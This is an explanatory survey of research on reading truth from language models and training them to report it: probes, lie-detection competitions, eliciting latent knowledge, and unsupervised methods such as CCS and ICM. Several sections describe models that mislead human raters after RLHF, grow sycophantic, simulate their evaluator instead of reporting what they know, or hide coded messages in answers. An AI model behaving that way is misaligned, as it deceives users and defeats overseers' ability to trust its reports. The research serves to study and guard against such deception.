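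Post-training appears to make sycophancy harder for probes to detect. Probes trained on four of the kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base versions of two Llama models. In the chat versions, the AUROC fell to 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter one.

A readable signal may also have little effect on what the model writes. Ying and colleagues altered the smaller model's states along each direction while it answered factual questions. Most of the specialised directions made correct answers more probable relative to wrong ones, by about 5% on average, but the general direction made them slightly less probable. A direction that is useful for monitoring a model may therefore not help make it more truthful.

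### Statements that are neither

A probe with two labels must label every statement true or false, even those the model has learned nothing about. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) added a third label, "neither", and tested 16 open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. The statements for the third label used invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate".

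Ordinary probes often confidently classified these statements as true or false, even when the researchers gave the probes a way to signal uncertainty. The researchers then built a probe from three classifiers, one for each label, that examined every word of the statement instead of only the final full stop. This probe separated the three groups much better and transferred better between topics.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that the directions for "true" and "false" in a model's internal states were almost entirely separate, rather than opposite ends of one line. The effective rank of the two directions was 1.93, on a scale where 1 means they lie on a single line and 2 means they are entirely separate. A low score for truth is therefore not the same as a high score for falsehood, and a developer who treats them as the same will mistake missing information for a sign that a statement is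 false.

It is less clear what the third signal represents. The name of the invented city "Staakess" is also a strange string of letters, so the probe may be responding to unfamiliar names. The researchers invented names because they could not know which real facts were missing from the models' training data, and they acknowledge that the result needs checking on natural examples.

### Truth or recall

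If unfamiliarity produces its own signal, the signal for "true" might reflect familiarity. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that internal states mainly show whether a model is recalling something it has learned, regardless of whether the result is correct. The paper's example is Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago". A model can use this association to answer correctly that he studied there, or wrongly that he was born there.

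Llama 3 8B answered 3,506 of 12,293 factual questions correctly. To sort the errors, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the name of the question's subject to the point where the model produces its answer. They attributed an error to an association with the subject if the block changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average correct answer. Of the errors, 1,406 met this test and 7,381 did not.

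| | Errors driven by an association | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of detection methods | 0.48–0.69 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Share the model learned to refuse after training | 33% | 82% |

The sorting method ensures that answers in the first group depend heavily on the subject's name, as correct answers do. But Cheang and colleagues found that the two groups were also similar in measurements they had not used for sorting, such as how strongly the model represented the subject in its early layers.

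Errors driven by an association, which are hard to detect, are common on subjects people are likely to ask about. For the best-known subjects, 14% of all answers were association-driven errors and 34% were other errors, so about three in ten mistakes were driven by an association. For the most obscure subjects, about one in a hundred mistakes were.

Vicidomini's results partly fit this account. A full linear probe had an AUROC of 0.989 on 45 well-known facts but 0.854 on a set of obscure ones, and the model correctly completed only 32% of a sample from the obscure set. A probe cannot read out a fact that the model never learned, which may explain some of the drop, but the two sets also differ in other ways.

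Recall does not explain everything, however. Probes in the middle layers can tell "Paris is in France" from "Paris is not in France", even though the association between "Paris" and "France" is equally familiar in both. The two lines of research also gave the model different tasks. Cheang and colleagues examined answers that the model had just produced, where an error usually means that it had no better answer. Poulis and colleagues gave the model finished statements to read, and it can recognise a false one if it has learned the correct fact.

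### Why a probe does not escape the argument from labels

A probe reads something the model learned without being taught anybody's verdicts, but building one still requires someone to label statements as true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that these labels reflect human knowledge, which may differ from what the model has absorbed, so a probe can end up capturing its designers' labelling choices.

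A direction for "true" and a direction for "widely believed" would give the same scores on most claims. Nearly everyone who has a view about which country Paris is in is right, so accuracy on a dataset of cities cannot show which of the two a probe has found, and neither can transfer to other uncontroversial topics. Telling them apart requires claims on which the common belief is wrong. The signal itself may lean towards belief, since Ravfogel and colleagues describe the "truth" that language models encode as consistency with the majority of their training examples.

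A linear probe trained on wrong labels can learn to treat popular myths as true only if the model's states distinguish those myths from other false claims. Otherwise, a few mislabelled myths would act like random errors. But models do carry information about what people believe. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained a probe to separate falsehoods that people of a given era accepted from falsehoods they would have rejected. It was right 95.2% of the time. A truth probe trained with myths labelled as true could use the same information.

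The same study comes closest to testing whether truth and belief separate. The researchers chose 15 historical figures and types, including Charles Darwin and a generic Athenian chronicler, and collected 120 false statements for each that the person would probably have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They matched these with false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected. They then applied a truth probe, trained on ordinary true and false statements, to Llama 3.3 70B:

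| Statements | Average probe score |
|---|---|
| True, and accepted at the time | +0.41 |
| False, but believed at the time | −1.10 |
| False, and rejected at the time | −0.97 |

The probe scored the once-popular falsehoods as low as other falsehoods. Its direction was also almost exactly perpendicular to the direction for what people of the era believed. This is evidence that a truth probe responds to more than whether many people have held a claim or whether its words often occur together, such as "aether" and "light".

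But the model's training text includes the modern books that explain why the aether was abandoned. The labels also come from today's consensus. The researchers asked for claims that are false by modern scientific or historical consensus, and had one language model write the statements and another audit them. The test can therefore separate truth from past belief, but not from what people believe now.

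A stricter test would need claims that most people, and most of the model's training text, get wrong. Researchers would have to establish the correct answers by some means other than opinion and keep all such claims out of the probe's training set. They would also need matched falsehoods that nobody believes, to check that a low score did not just reflect an unusual topic.

One way to meet these conditions is to use a model whose training text ends before a discovery. Doctors commonly blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid until research in the 1980s showed that a bacterium causes many of them. If a probe on a model trained only on earlier text marked the bacterial explanation as true, its signal would reflect more than the beliefs of the time. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the older text might not contain enough evidence for anyone to reach the right answer. Krestnikov's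 experiments suggest that failure is likely when an error is consistent and the text contains no other evidence against it.

Tests designed for a different purpose often remove the claims that would be informative here. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) asks a model each question five times and discards the questions on which the model's answer disagrees with the accepted truth. This suits a study of lying, which needs cases where the model has the right answer and states a wrong one, but it leaves only questions on which the model and the answer key agree.

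Probe readings can also change when developers train the model further. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned models to speak as historical figures, and the probe's scores for falsehoods those figures believed moved only 5% of the way from the average for false statements to the average for true ones. They also trained models on bad medical advice, which is known to produce harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects. In the 70-billion-parameter model, scores for false claims about historical atrocities then moved 28% of the way. That model defended false statements in 56% of cases when challenged, compared with 14% for the models trained to speak as historical figures. A probe may therefore help show whether training has changed more than how a model speaks, but a changed reading does not show whether the new view is correct.

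### A competition to detect lies

Detecting lies avoids part of the labelling problem, because a lie depends on what the speaker believes. Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) announced a lie-detection competition, organised with the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University. The organisers count a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false, and they measure belief much as the MASK benchmark does. In July 2026, 19 teams submitted detectors. In one track, the detectors could only read the conversation and question the suspect model, with a smaller model helping as a judge. In the other, they could also use the suspect model's internal states.

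EleutherAI, a research group that competed, reports these average AUROC scores on the two sets of validation data, called Iris and Notus:

| Method | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' judge model, reading the conversation | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Organisers' best probe overall | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| EleutherAI, without internal states | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| EleutherAI, with internal states | 0.99 | 0.90 |

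Another team, SAIN, overtook EleutherAI on the last day, averaging roughly 0.95 without internal states and 0.97 with them. The organisers were to decide the final placings on data the teams had not seen.

Internal states added little to EleutherAI's detection of dishonest replies. Its main method had the judge model answer the question itself, list the factual claims in the suspect's reply, and then decide whether the reply was honest. The version that used internal states relied on a probe only when a conversation involved software tools and the judge found no claims to check. All five probes that EleutherAI examined afterwards did significantly worse than chance on at least one kind of deception, giving lies lower deception scores than honest answers.

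The judge succeeded partly because models' knowledge overlaps. EleutherAI collected 60 trivia questions that one model always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, then attached the same apology for not knowing the answer to all of them. Because the replies were identical, their wording could not reveal which were lies. Three judge models achieved AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76, and checking whether a judge could answer the question gave about 0.82. This check works because models trained on similar text tend to answer the same questions correctly. For the same reason, a judge is unlikely to notice a false answer that it would also give.

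EleutherAI found the definition of a lie too broad in some cases. One model stated that Ankara is in Turkey, said it would now give a deceptive answer for the exercise, and then said Ankara is in Luxembourg. In the data, this counts as a lie, although nobody could have been misled. Sarcasm poses the same problem, because the speaker says something false without wanting to be believed.

In other cases the definition is too narrow. A model working on a long task may leave out an unwelcome result or describe weak evidence as strong, without making a clearly false claim. An annotator then has no statement to compare with the model's belief, and a judge weaker than the model may be unable to tell a poor judgement from a dishonest one. EleutherAI also suspects that current labelling methods make it hard, perhaps impossible, to build a dataset of lies that only a model's internal states could expose.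 Without such a dataset, a competition can't show how much probes add to a careful reading of the conversation.

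## Why correct answers on checkable questions may not carry over to uncheckable ones

Even if developers train a model only on questions that people can check with confidence, and every label is correct, the model could still learn either of two rules: "give the true answer" or "give the answer the checker would accept". The two rules produce the same answers throughout training and differ only on questions that people cannot check, where a model's judgement would be most useful.

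### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's devices. The system includes a predictor, a model trained to forecast what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge the forecast videos, and the system carries out the actions whose videos look best to them.

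Some sequences of actions are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief put up a screen that shows the camera a picture of the diamond while the thief takes the real one. The forecast video would still appear to show the diamond in place. But to forecast that video, the predictor must have predicted that the screen would go up, so its internal states contain information about the tampering. Getting a model to report such information honestly is called eliciting latent knowledge, where "latent" means hidden from the person asking.

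An obvious approach is to train a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" Developers would train it on scenes simple enough for people to label with confidence. Two kinds of reporter would fit those labels: a direct translator, which puts the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms, and a human simulator, which answers with what a person watching the video would believe.

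| Scene | Label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | in the room | in the room | in the room |
| A thief takes it in full view | gone | gone | gone |
| A thief takes it behind the screen | none, because people cannot tell | gone | in the room |

Both reporters have the same loss, so training on the labels doesn't favor the direct translator. If people also make predictable mistakes on the training scenes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces those mistakes.

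Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work in the worst case. They reject a method if they can describe any plausible situation in which it produces the wrong reporter. Their examples therefore show what could go wrong, but not how often it would.

### Labels from better-informed people

Developers could try to label some scenes that fool an observer. One proposal is to have a person operate the vault and try to deceive people watching the video. The operator knows the trick, so they can label the scene correctly, and a reporter that simulates the observers would get it wrong.

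But the labels would still fit a reporter that simulates a more careful person. Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. A reporter that checked for all 100 would catch every trick the operators used. It would miss a trick based on a physical effect that nobody knows about, even if the predictor had learned that effect.

AI assistants could help people understand more, and so label more questions. Christiano and colleagues object that training a network may produce some knowledge with far fewer resources than any process that people can follow. When resources are limited, the predictor could then still have information that the best-assisted person lacks. Better evaluators help by leaving fewer questions on which the two reporters disagree, but they do not show which reporter the developers have.

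### When honest answers are true

Friedl and colleagues state this problem mathematically. They call the unwanted result an evaluation simulator, because the evaluator a model learns to imitate could be automatic or human. In their example, a model is trained to judge whether computer code is correct, using examples that a human engineer has labeled without error. Later, the model receives code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find. It could answer "flawed", which is true, or "correct", which is what the engineer would say, and both policies fit the training data.

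Let Y be the fact in question, o what the model observes, D its answer, and E the evaluator's verdict. Let P_A stand for the probabilities in the model's own picture of the world. Then

truthful answer: D = Y

honest answer: D = the value y with the highest P_A(Y = y | o)

rewarded answer: D = E

When the developers cannot observe Y, the reward can depend on it only through E.

An honest answer can be false, but Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful answers are the same under two conditions. The model's observations must determine the answer, and the model must perform almost as well as possible even after changes to its environment. For example, if a weather station's wind gauge jams and always shows no wind, a model told about the fault should stop relying on the gauge.

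The proof uses a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which shows that any system adapting this well must have an almost accurate picture of what causes what. Let δ be the most expected reward the model loses compared with the best possible answers. The errors in its probabilities are at most Cδ, for some constant C. If the observations settle the question, the correct answer has a true probability of 1, so the model must give it a probability of at least 1 − Cδ. When Cδ is below one half, the correct answer gets more than half the probability, so the model's best guess is always right.

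This gives developers a reason to reward true answers, because for such a capable model the true answer is also the honest one. But the theorem has demanding conditions and does not cover most settings in which the model's answers change the facts it is asked about. It also does not show that training will produce a model that reports its best guess.

### Predictable mistakes in the feedback

If the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, the best-performing model will be dishonest. Friedl and colleagues call a mistake learnable if, given what the model observes, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Suppose that 95% of programs of a certain kind are flawed, but the engineer approves 80% of all programs of that kind. Answering "correct" matches the engineer's verdict 80% of the time and answering "flawed" matches it 20% of the time, so "correct"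 earns more reward, even though a capable model's best guess would be that the program is flawed. As with the claim classifier, occasional random mistakes do not have this effect.

The theorem that every such model is "dishonest" is weaker than it sounds, because the paper's definition requires only one dishonest answer. The proof covers only the questions on which the evaluator's mistakes are predictable. On other questions, the model's best guess can still match the evaluator's verdict.

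### Perfect feedback and the remaining risk

The paper's main theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. It states that if a training method could produce any model that performs perfectly in training, it could produce the evaluation simulator.

The proof compares two goals, telling the truth and matching the evaluator. Because the evaluator is always right in training, the same answers are best for both goals. A model that matches the evaluator on every question therefore gets a perfect score in training, so the method may produce it. That model gives the wrong answer to any question that the evaluator would get wrong.

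The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it gives no probabilities, so it does not show that an evaluation simulator is a more likely result than an honest model.

Proper scoring rules do not avoid the problem, because they reward honesty only when somebody will score the answer. Friedl and colleagues make a similar comparison with well-designed auctions, where bidders reveal how much they value an object because the winner receives it. A model answering users after training usually receives no reward for honesty, so its behaviour depends on what it learned in training.

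### What the theorem assumes

The theorem depends most on the assumption that training does not favour one model over another that performs equally well. Friedl and colleagues define this partly in terms of what developers know: as far as they know, training may produce either model. The conclusion follows quickly from this assumption. Real training algorithms do favour some solutions over others, and the theorem would not apply if developers could show that theirs favours honest models. The theorem is mainly useful for showing that developers need such an argument, because correct feedback on more questions cannot guarantee an honest model while the evaluator would still err on others.

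The theorem also assumes that feedback depends only on the model's answers. A developer who could read a model's beliefs from its internal states could reward answers that match them. But a probe for those beliefs would need labelled examples, which brings back the same ambiguity.

Finally, Friedl and colleagues assume that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables. This assumption fails in an example from Christiano and colleagues, where a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault or in a thief's bag, while the predictor records what is at each point in space. Translating between these is easy, but a predictor might use concepts that have no clear human equivalent, and then it would be unclear what an honest answer is. Dropping the assumption makes the developers' task harder, so it does not avoid the theorem's conclusion.

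### Whether training would favour the honest reporter

Training may favour simple solutions, which gives some reason to hope that it will produce a direct translator rather than a human simulator. A direct translator only has to look up the relevant information and put it into words, while a human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason.

Christiano and colleagues reply that which reporter is simpler depends on the size of the predictor. Suppose a human simulator needs a million parameters. A direct translator might need 100,000 for a small predictor but 10 million for a large one that represents the world very differently from the way people do. A penalty on complexity would then select the translator for the small predictor and the simulator for the large one. If this is right, success with small models would be weak evidence about larger ones. But a language model has already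 learned a lot about both the facts and people's beliefs in pretraining, so the number of parameters needed to build either reporter from scratch may be a poor guide to which one fine-tuning finds.

Penalizing computing time is more promising. A human simulator has to redo a person's reasoning, while a translator can reuse the predictor's work. The penalty fails if the training questions require only easy human reasoning, but Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a well-chosen set of questions would make the translator faster.

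"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising reporters for using results that the predictor computes late. A reporter that relies on the forecast video would receive the highest penalty, because the predictor computes the video last. The paper gives a counterexample in which a thief first tampers with the camera and then steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. The predictor can work out that people will believe the diamond is safe before it works out whether the thief takes it. A reporter that relies on the earlier result receives a smaller penalty, but it wrongly says the diamond is safe when the thief has taken it.

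The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where the three worked, then invited the public to propose solutions. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. A proposal could win by overcoming every counterexample that ARC had published, even if ARC could think of a new one. These are some of the main ideas:

| Proposal | Why it might work | ARC's counterexample |
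|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | A human simulator gives the same answer whenever two videos look the same | The reporter uses the internal state to choose at random among the situations that fit the video |
| Reward answers that help another AI system with a task | True answers should be useful | The reporter hides a code in answers that people cannot check |
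| Penalise sudden changes in the answers | If the screen goes up a little faster each time, the simulator's answer flips once the camera misses it | The internal states may also change suddenly, as adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning |
| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | A small update should keep an honest reporter honest | A predictor may begin to use a new method of prediction, for which a simulator is easier to add |
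| Change the internal state until one answer changes, then check the other answers | The answers should change in a way that makes sense | The reporter treats the change as a coded instruction and describes what a person would expect |

The idea in the first row earned only honourable mentions, because ARC had already published a similar counterexample. Several of the proposals use internal states, so access to those states is not enough to solve the problem in the worst case. But the counterexamples are constructed, and nobody has shown that ordinary training would find the reporters they describe. ARC says some of them require further pessimistic assumptions. It expected that one proposal would, in practice, produce a reporter that translates directly in some places and imitates people in others.

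### Training on human ratings

Experiments on human ratings test a more ordinary version of the problem, in which people can check an answer but have little time. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model predicts people's ratings. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on ratings of such arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. In the other task, the model wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

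The researchers then paid people to judge the results, with 3 minutes for each answer and 10 for each program:

| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Judgements that were wrong, before → after training | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
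| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The trained models were barely more accurate, but they invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers, and some of their faulty programs passed every test that the judges wrote. In a control run that rewarded actual correctness, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often. Wen and colleagues concluded that the models had learned to exploit people's weaknesses because the reward was flawed.

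In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report problems in the code that weaken this conclusion. The stories average about 5,000 tokens, but the training program cut them to fewer than 500. GPT-4o compared the two versions and judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models received none of the story. The model being trained could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and the reward models could not recognise one, so training could improve little except how convincing the answers sounded.

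Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with general preferences using the full stories, a newer model and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again but kept their other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original result therefore depended on the older model or the prompt as well as on the cut stories. They did not repeat the human study, the version with ratings of arguments or the programming task, in which the original study's code had also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

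The original study is therefore poor evidence about ordinary training on ratings. The original team told the critics that it limited the information by design, because human raters often lack the full context. That is true of uncheckable questions, but it would justify hiding the story only from the rater. Testing whether a model reports what it has found or what the rater will accept requires showing the full story to the model but not to the rater. Neither team reported an experiment like this.

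### Agreeing with the user

There is better evidence that people rating a chatbot's replies are more likely to prefer those that match the user's beliefs. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who found this pattern and also found that training a chatbot to score well on models of these preferences sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering.

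Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a small preference for agreement can have a large effect. In the standard mathematical description of RLHF, training changes the probability of each answer y according to

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(βr(y))

where r is the reward and β measures how strongly training pursues it. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the untrained model agrees 30% of the time. If every agreeing answer earns half a point more than every correction, the rate of agreement becomes

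0.3 × e^(0.5β) / (0.3 × e^(0.5β) + 0.7)

The rate of agreement is 41% for β = 1 and 76% for β = 4. If corrections earn half a point more instead, agreement falls to 5% for β = 4. Training therefore makes whichever kind of answer earns more reward more common.

In practice, rewards vary within each group. Shapira and colleagues prove that under weak training pressure, agreement increases if agreeing answers have the higher average reward. Under strong pressure, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can increase agreement even if corrections have the higher average. The effect is smaller when the original model almost always corrects the user. If it initially agrees 1% of the time, the same half-point advantage raises agreement to 1.6% for β = 1 and 7% for β = 4.

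In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such differences in reward were common and changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they tried. The bias comes from the raters' preference, the kind of learnable mistake that Friedl and colleagues' theorem describes. Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop sycophancy from increasing. But they define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief, so measuring it requires knowing which beliefs are false. That is possible for arithmetic, but not for a question that nobody can check.

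### Strong students and weak teachers

Researchers cannot yet test how people would supervise a model that knows far more than they do, so they let a weak model take the place of the people. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced this experiment in 2023, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes its steps. A small model learns from correct labels and then labels new examples. A larger model, the student, learns from those imperfect labels. Another copy of the larger model learns from correct labels, to show what it could achieve. The result is the share of the gap that the student closes:

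performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (best possible − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the copy trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and that copy.

Burns and colleagues found that students could surpass their teachers, which shows that a model need not copy every mistake in its labels. But Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) report in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that when the kind of data changes, training a student directly on its teachers' labels often leaves it worse than the teachers. Their alternative learns which of several teachers to rely on, and it did over 30% better than other methods on the changed data. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students taught by weak models still tend to do worse than models trained on correct labels. Its method uses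 a model's internal states to decide which of the weak labels to trust.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, explain when a student improves on its teacher, for a simple class of learning methods and squared error. Let f be the true answers and e the teacher's errors. Split each into a part that the student can represent, marked P, and a part that it cannot, marked Q. With unlimited examples, the average squared errors are

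teacher: ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖²

student: ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qf‖²

The student reproduces the teacher's errors that it can represent and loses the rest, along with any part of the truth that it cannot represent. If it could represent everything, both Q terms would be zero and it would copy the teacher exactly. In this setting, a student can therefore surpass its teacher only if there are things it cannot represent. The result does not carry over directly to language models, because their training is more complicated and they start with knowledge from pretraining.

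Even unlimited unlabelled data may not show whether the student has improved. To adapt one of Li and Cai's examples, let u, z and v be independent features that are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The teacher's answer is always 2u + z + v, and the student can use u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z. Now consider two possible truths:

| Average squared error | If the truth is ½u + v | If the truth is −½u − v |
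|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student | 4.25 | 8.25 |

The student is worse than its teacher in one case and better in the other, although the inputs, the teacher's answers and the student's answers are the same in both. Only correct labels can show which case applies. Li and Cai prove that a few such labels can be enough to choose among several teachers, because the number needed depends on how many differences between the resulting students remain unresolved, not on the student's size. But the labels have to carry information about the quantities in doubt, which is hard to arrange if those quantities concern questions nobody can check.

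Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, reach a similarly mixed conclusion from different assumptions. They treat a model's answers as a mixture of several hidden "concepts", and assume that the desired model differs from the original mainly in how often it uses each one. Training on weak labels then leaves an error that more data cannot remove, even if the strong model revises the labels first. An idealised procedure can remove the error by combining the weak labels with data from the strong model, so the necessary information can exist even when current methods fail to use it. However, this procedure may be impractical for real tasks.

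### From easy questions to hard ones

If people can label only easy questions, developers need a model trained on those labels to get hard questions right too. Two studies from 2024 were encouraging. Peter Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. Zhiqing Sun and colleagues found that reward models trained on easy problems could be useful on harder ones, although models fine-tuned on easy answers did not necessarily improve.

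Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty more finely. They took the results of thousands of language models on six sets of questions and fitted a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

They then sorted each set into ten groups by difficulty, fine-tuned models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Training usually helped most on groups of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and sometimes the model did worse than before training. Models trained only on the easiest questions in MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, improved on other easy groups but quickly got worse on harder ones.

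The ARC set of science questions has only 1,170 items, or 117 in each training group, so too little data may explain why there was almost no gain there. The effect also depends on the training method. Kordi and colleagues found that training on hard questions often failed to help with easy ones. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), which used reinforcement learning, found that models trained on the hardest problems did better at every level than those trained on easier ones. But both studies suggest that easy questions alone are a poor training set.

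Kordi and colleagues' results provide less evidence about whether a model would become an evaluation simulator. Their hardest questions are those that most language models get wrong, so a trained model may fail on them because it cannot find the answer. In the example of the subtle flaw, the model can find an answer that the engineer cannot. These two kinds of difficulty are largely separate, since Kordi and colleagues found that most human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, had little or no correlation with what is hard for models. A model could therefore do badly on their test and still report its conclusions honestly, or do well and still defer to its evaluator's mistakes.

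## Training for truth without labels, by consistency and mutual prediction

Some questions are too hard for anyone to label, but their true answers must still be consistent with one another. If Canberra is the capital of Australia, then Sydney is not. Several methods therefore assign "true" or "false" to every statement in a set, looking for labels that have few contradictions and help predict one another. Researchers call this unsupervised elicitation because nobody gives the model any truth labels. It can recover the truth only if the correct labels meet these two criteria better than incorrect ones do.

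### Opposite scores for "yes" and "no"

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way to train a probe without labels. A clear yes-or-no question has exactly one right answer, so a probe for truth should give "yes" and "no" opposite scores. The method has four steps:

1. Answer each question both ways, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
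2. Give both versions to the language model and record its internal states.
3. Subtract the average "yes" state from each "yes" state, and do the same for "no", so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word.
4. Train a linear probe to turn each state into a probability that the answer is correct.

If the probe gives "yes" the probability p₁ and "no" the probability p₂, the loss on that question is

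(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 50% every time, so the second term penalises indecision:

- 90% for both answers: 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45
- 50% for both answers: 0 + 0.25 = 0.25
- 90% for one and 10% for the other: 0 + 0.01 = 0.01

The loss is the same whether the true answer or the false one gets the 90%, so it doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". In their tests, Burns and colleagues chose the end that gave the higher accuracy, which requires some labels. They suggest that statements of the form "A and B" could be used to identify the "true" end without labels.

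Across five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. A misleading prompt that began with wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss can be zero even when the scores have nothing to do with the right answer. The scores can instead depend on any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. The loss is zero if p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0 whenever the property is present, and p₁ = 0 and p₂ = 1 whenever it is absent.

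The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, so the researchers tested whether it would, using film reviews that a model had to classify as positive or negative. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, CCS often learned to detect which word was there, and its accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. In a more realistic test, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and gave her randomly chosen opinion of the review. CCS then learned Alice's opinion. Methods that look for the main differences between the paired states, without using the CCS loss, behaved similarly. CCS probably succeeded in earlier tests because truth was the most prominent difference in those datasets.

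### Labels that predict one another

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) adds a stronger requirement. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, score a whole labelling by

U = α × Σ ln P(label i | statement i, all the other labelled statements) − number of contradictions

The pretrained model supplies the probabilities by predicting each statement's label from the other statements and their labels. The sum is high when the labels follow a pattern the model recognises, and α, which usually starts at 50, sets how much the sum counts relative to contradictions.

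An example with four statements shows what each part does:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Cheating on a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests.

There are 16 ways to label these. Only four remain if exactly one of each comparison and its reverse must be true. Two of the four are mixed, such as favouring honesty but also cheating, and the model predicts them poorly. The other two are mirror images, so logic alone can't decide between them. One favours honesty and correct code, and the other favours lying and cheating. The model scores the first higher because it has learned from its training text how people use the word "harmless".

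With thousands of statements, nobody can try every labelling, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Label a few statements at random, typically eight, and remove any contradictions.
2. Pick a statement, which may already have a label, and give it the label the model considers most probable given the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of relabelling the pair and keep the one with the highest score.
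4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls by d, keep it with probability e^(−d/T).
5. Lower T gradually and repeat from step 2.

Step 4 lets the search escape a poor early guess. The search accepts a 5-point drop 61% of the time when T is 10, but less than 1% of the time when T is 1. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

| Task | Trained on the dataset's labels | Trained on GPT-4o's labels | Trained on ICM's labels | CCS |
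|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Guessing which of two bloggers is male | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% | not tested |

The row on helpful replies compares ICM with labels from one person per item. It doesn't measure truth, because a majority vote of four people decided the correct answers. The blogging task is better evidence that a model can surpass human labels, because there is a fact about who wrote each post, and people were right only 60% of the time. The TruthfulQA result is harder to interpret, because Wen and colleagues could not check whether the pretraining text included the benchmark's answers.

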